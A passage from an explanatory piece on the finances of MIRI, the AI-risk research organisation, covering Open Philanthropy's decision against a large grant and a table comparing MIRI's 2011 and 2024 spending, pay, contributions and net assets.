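Researchers later became much more expensive for MIRI. Some years after Karnofsky's critique, Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers at $250,000 to $375,000 each a year. Each would have cost more than the whole payroll of early 2011. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of that size. After a review that included reports from eight academics, it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its main mathematical research program and, more tentatively, that the program had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support.

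MIRI eventually had the sort of budget its staff had described in 2011. According to ProPublica, it spent $3.7 million in 2018 and more than $5 million every year from 2019 to 2024. The money paid for a much larger research staff, but MIRI did not build a Friendly AI.

| | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $955,744 | $6,508,701 |
| Pay for officers and other employees | $320,630 | $4,306,304 |
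| Pay as a share of spending | 34% | 66% |
| Contributions | $664,211 | $595,907 |
| Net assets at year's end | $430,443 | $15,242,215 |

Spending in 2024 was 6.8 times the 2011 figure, or nearly five times after adjusting for inflation. But donors gave less in 2024 than in 2011, even before that adjustment. MIRI covered about three quarters of its 2024 costs from savings, which came largely from $25.8 million in contributions in 2021.
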